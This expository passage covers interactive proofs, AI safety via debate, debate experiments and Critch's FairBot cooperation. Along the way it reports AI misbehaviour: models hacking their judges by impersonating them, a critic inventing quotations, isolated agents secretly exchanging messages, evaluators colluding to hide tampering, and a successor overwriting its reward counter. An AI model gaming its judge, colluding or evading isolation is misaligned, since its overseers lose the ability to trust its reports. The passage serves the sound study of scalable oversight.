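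Adi Shamir proved the PSPACE result in 1990, building on work by others, and László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved the NEXP result the same year. In both cases the checker asks random questions and accepts a small chance of error. For example, suppose a prover wants to convince a colour-blind checker that two pens have different colours. The checker hides the pens, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. A prover that sees a difference will always be right. If the pens were the same colour, the prover would have to guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

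A second prover helps when the proof is too long to read. The checker can ask about a few lines, but a single prover could invent each line to fit its earlier answers. With two provers, the checker asks one for several related lines and the other for just one of them. The second prover doesn't know which other lines the checker requested, so it can't adjust its answer to match the first prover's. To agree reliably, both have to answer from the same fixed text. The full method first rewrites the proof so that any fault affects much of the text and a few questions can expose it.

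If the provers can exchange messages during the questioning, they are effectively one prover and the advantage disappears. But they can agree on a plan beforehand, and can even be identical copies, because the theorem holds for every plan they could make. In this respect the design is more robust than a panel of judges, which loses much of its value when the judges make the same mistakes. The provers must still be truly isolated, and in July 2026 OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages.

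Even NEXP contains only problems that some program could solve with enough time. The halting problem isn't one of them, so these proofs reduce the computation needed for checking, but Turing's theorem still applies.

### Two debaters and a judge

Another way to help a weak judge is to have a second agent ask the questions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and one wins only if the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

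Suppose two debaters are asked what a proposed successor will have in its memory after about a million steps, too many for the judge to follow. One debater, Alice, states the memory's contents at the end and at the halfway point. If her final claim is false, her account of at least one half of the run must contain an error. Her opponent, Bob, picks that half, Alice states what the memory contained in the middle of it, and they keep halving the disputed part in this way. After about 20 rounds they disagree over a single step, which the judge can check. The debaters still have to run the whole program to predict the result, but the judge can verify their prediction with very little work.

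Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play and a polynomial number of rounds, a polynomial-time judge of a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. The debaters can hear each other, so the method relies on their opposed interests rather than their isolation. If both were rewarded for appearing honest, they could collude on consistent lies. Irving and colleagues also worry that a very capable debater could hack the game so that both sides win forever, which would be wireheading by both debaters.

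In the original theory, the honest debater may also need an exponential number of steps. The halving method fails if the program involves chance, because Alice could invent a series of lucky events that are each plausible but absurd together. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols that handle chance and let the honest side win with polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

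Alice can also hide one false claim among so many true ones that nobody can find it. She might argue that a huge number is prime by dividing the possible factors into a million ranges and claiming that none of them contains a factor. Bob may know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but not know which range contains a factor. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) therefore has Bob estimate the probability that each claim is true. If Alice can't tell which claim is false either, she will struggle to show that his estimates are wrong.

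An agent that debates well might not be honest elsewhere. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) lists four things developers would have to establish: that the agent is good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest when deployed, and that its users can tolerate some errors.

### How debate works in practice

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six random pixels identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing which six pixels to reveal, the judge picked the honest debater's answer 88.9% of the time. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, which made honesty easier to defend than it would be in conversation.

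Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to hack the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its answers included text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When they trained the same model as both solver and critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

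The critic needed a word limit because, without one, it won almost every debate by writing at length, which impressed the judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and easily swayed it. They think debaters will hack the judge unless something restricts them. This is a serious qualification because the theory assumes a judge who gets the simplest steps right.

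People seem to benefit somewhat from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from one AI that argued for a single answer didn't help. Guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6% is still a weak basis for trusting a powerful machine. Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) may offer one explanation. It found that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

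### Programs that read each other's code

Agents can also use knowledge of each other to cooperate. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers a prisoner's dilemma that two programs play only once, so neither can punish the other later for defecting. Each program does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But each can read the other's code before choosing.

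Critch's program FairBot looks for a proof, at most *k* characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other when *k* is large enough, although they seem bound to defect because each needs a proof about the other first. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all got this wrong at first.

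Let *P* be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If *P* has a proof of at most *k* characters, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes *P* true. The formal system can use the code to prove "if *P* has a short proof, then *P*". By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if *P* has a proof, then *P*", with no limit on the proof's length, also proves *P*. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length, which shows that the argument still works for programs that have to stop searching.

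Löb's theorem prevents a machine from giving its successor blanket trust, but here it produces cooperation. The cases differ because FairBot makes the proved statement true by acting on the proof, whereas proving that an action is safe does not make it safe.

An earlier program cooperated only with exact copies of itself, so it would defect if the other program's code had even an extra comment. Critch's result covers programs with different code, as long as each cooperates when it finds a suitable proof. But searching through every proof of a useful length could take an enormous amount of time, and nobody knows how to prove much about the behaviour of a large neural network. If such proofs became practical, they would also help agents collude. Two evaluators might each verify, without exchanging a message, that the other will stay silent about tampering.

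### A trillion steps or forever

Suppose a group of agents wants to know whether a proposed successor will overwrite its reward counter. In principle, a debate of about 40 rounds could settle whether this happens in the first trillion steps, if the successor is deterministic, its memory is small enough to describe, and the debaters have enough compute to run it. The judge would then have good reason to believe the answer, even though it could never have run the successor itself.

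It is harder to determine whether the successor will *ever* overwrite the counter. A proof may settle this for a particular successor, but no general method exists for a group or a single machine. The judge is also part of the group, so it needs to be examined too. If another agent examines it, that agent must be examined in turn, and having the first agent certify the last doesn't complete the process. People eventually have to rely on a checker they have tested or verified themselves, as they would with a single machine.
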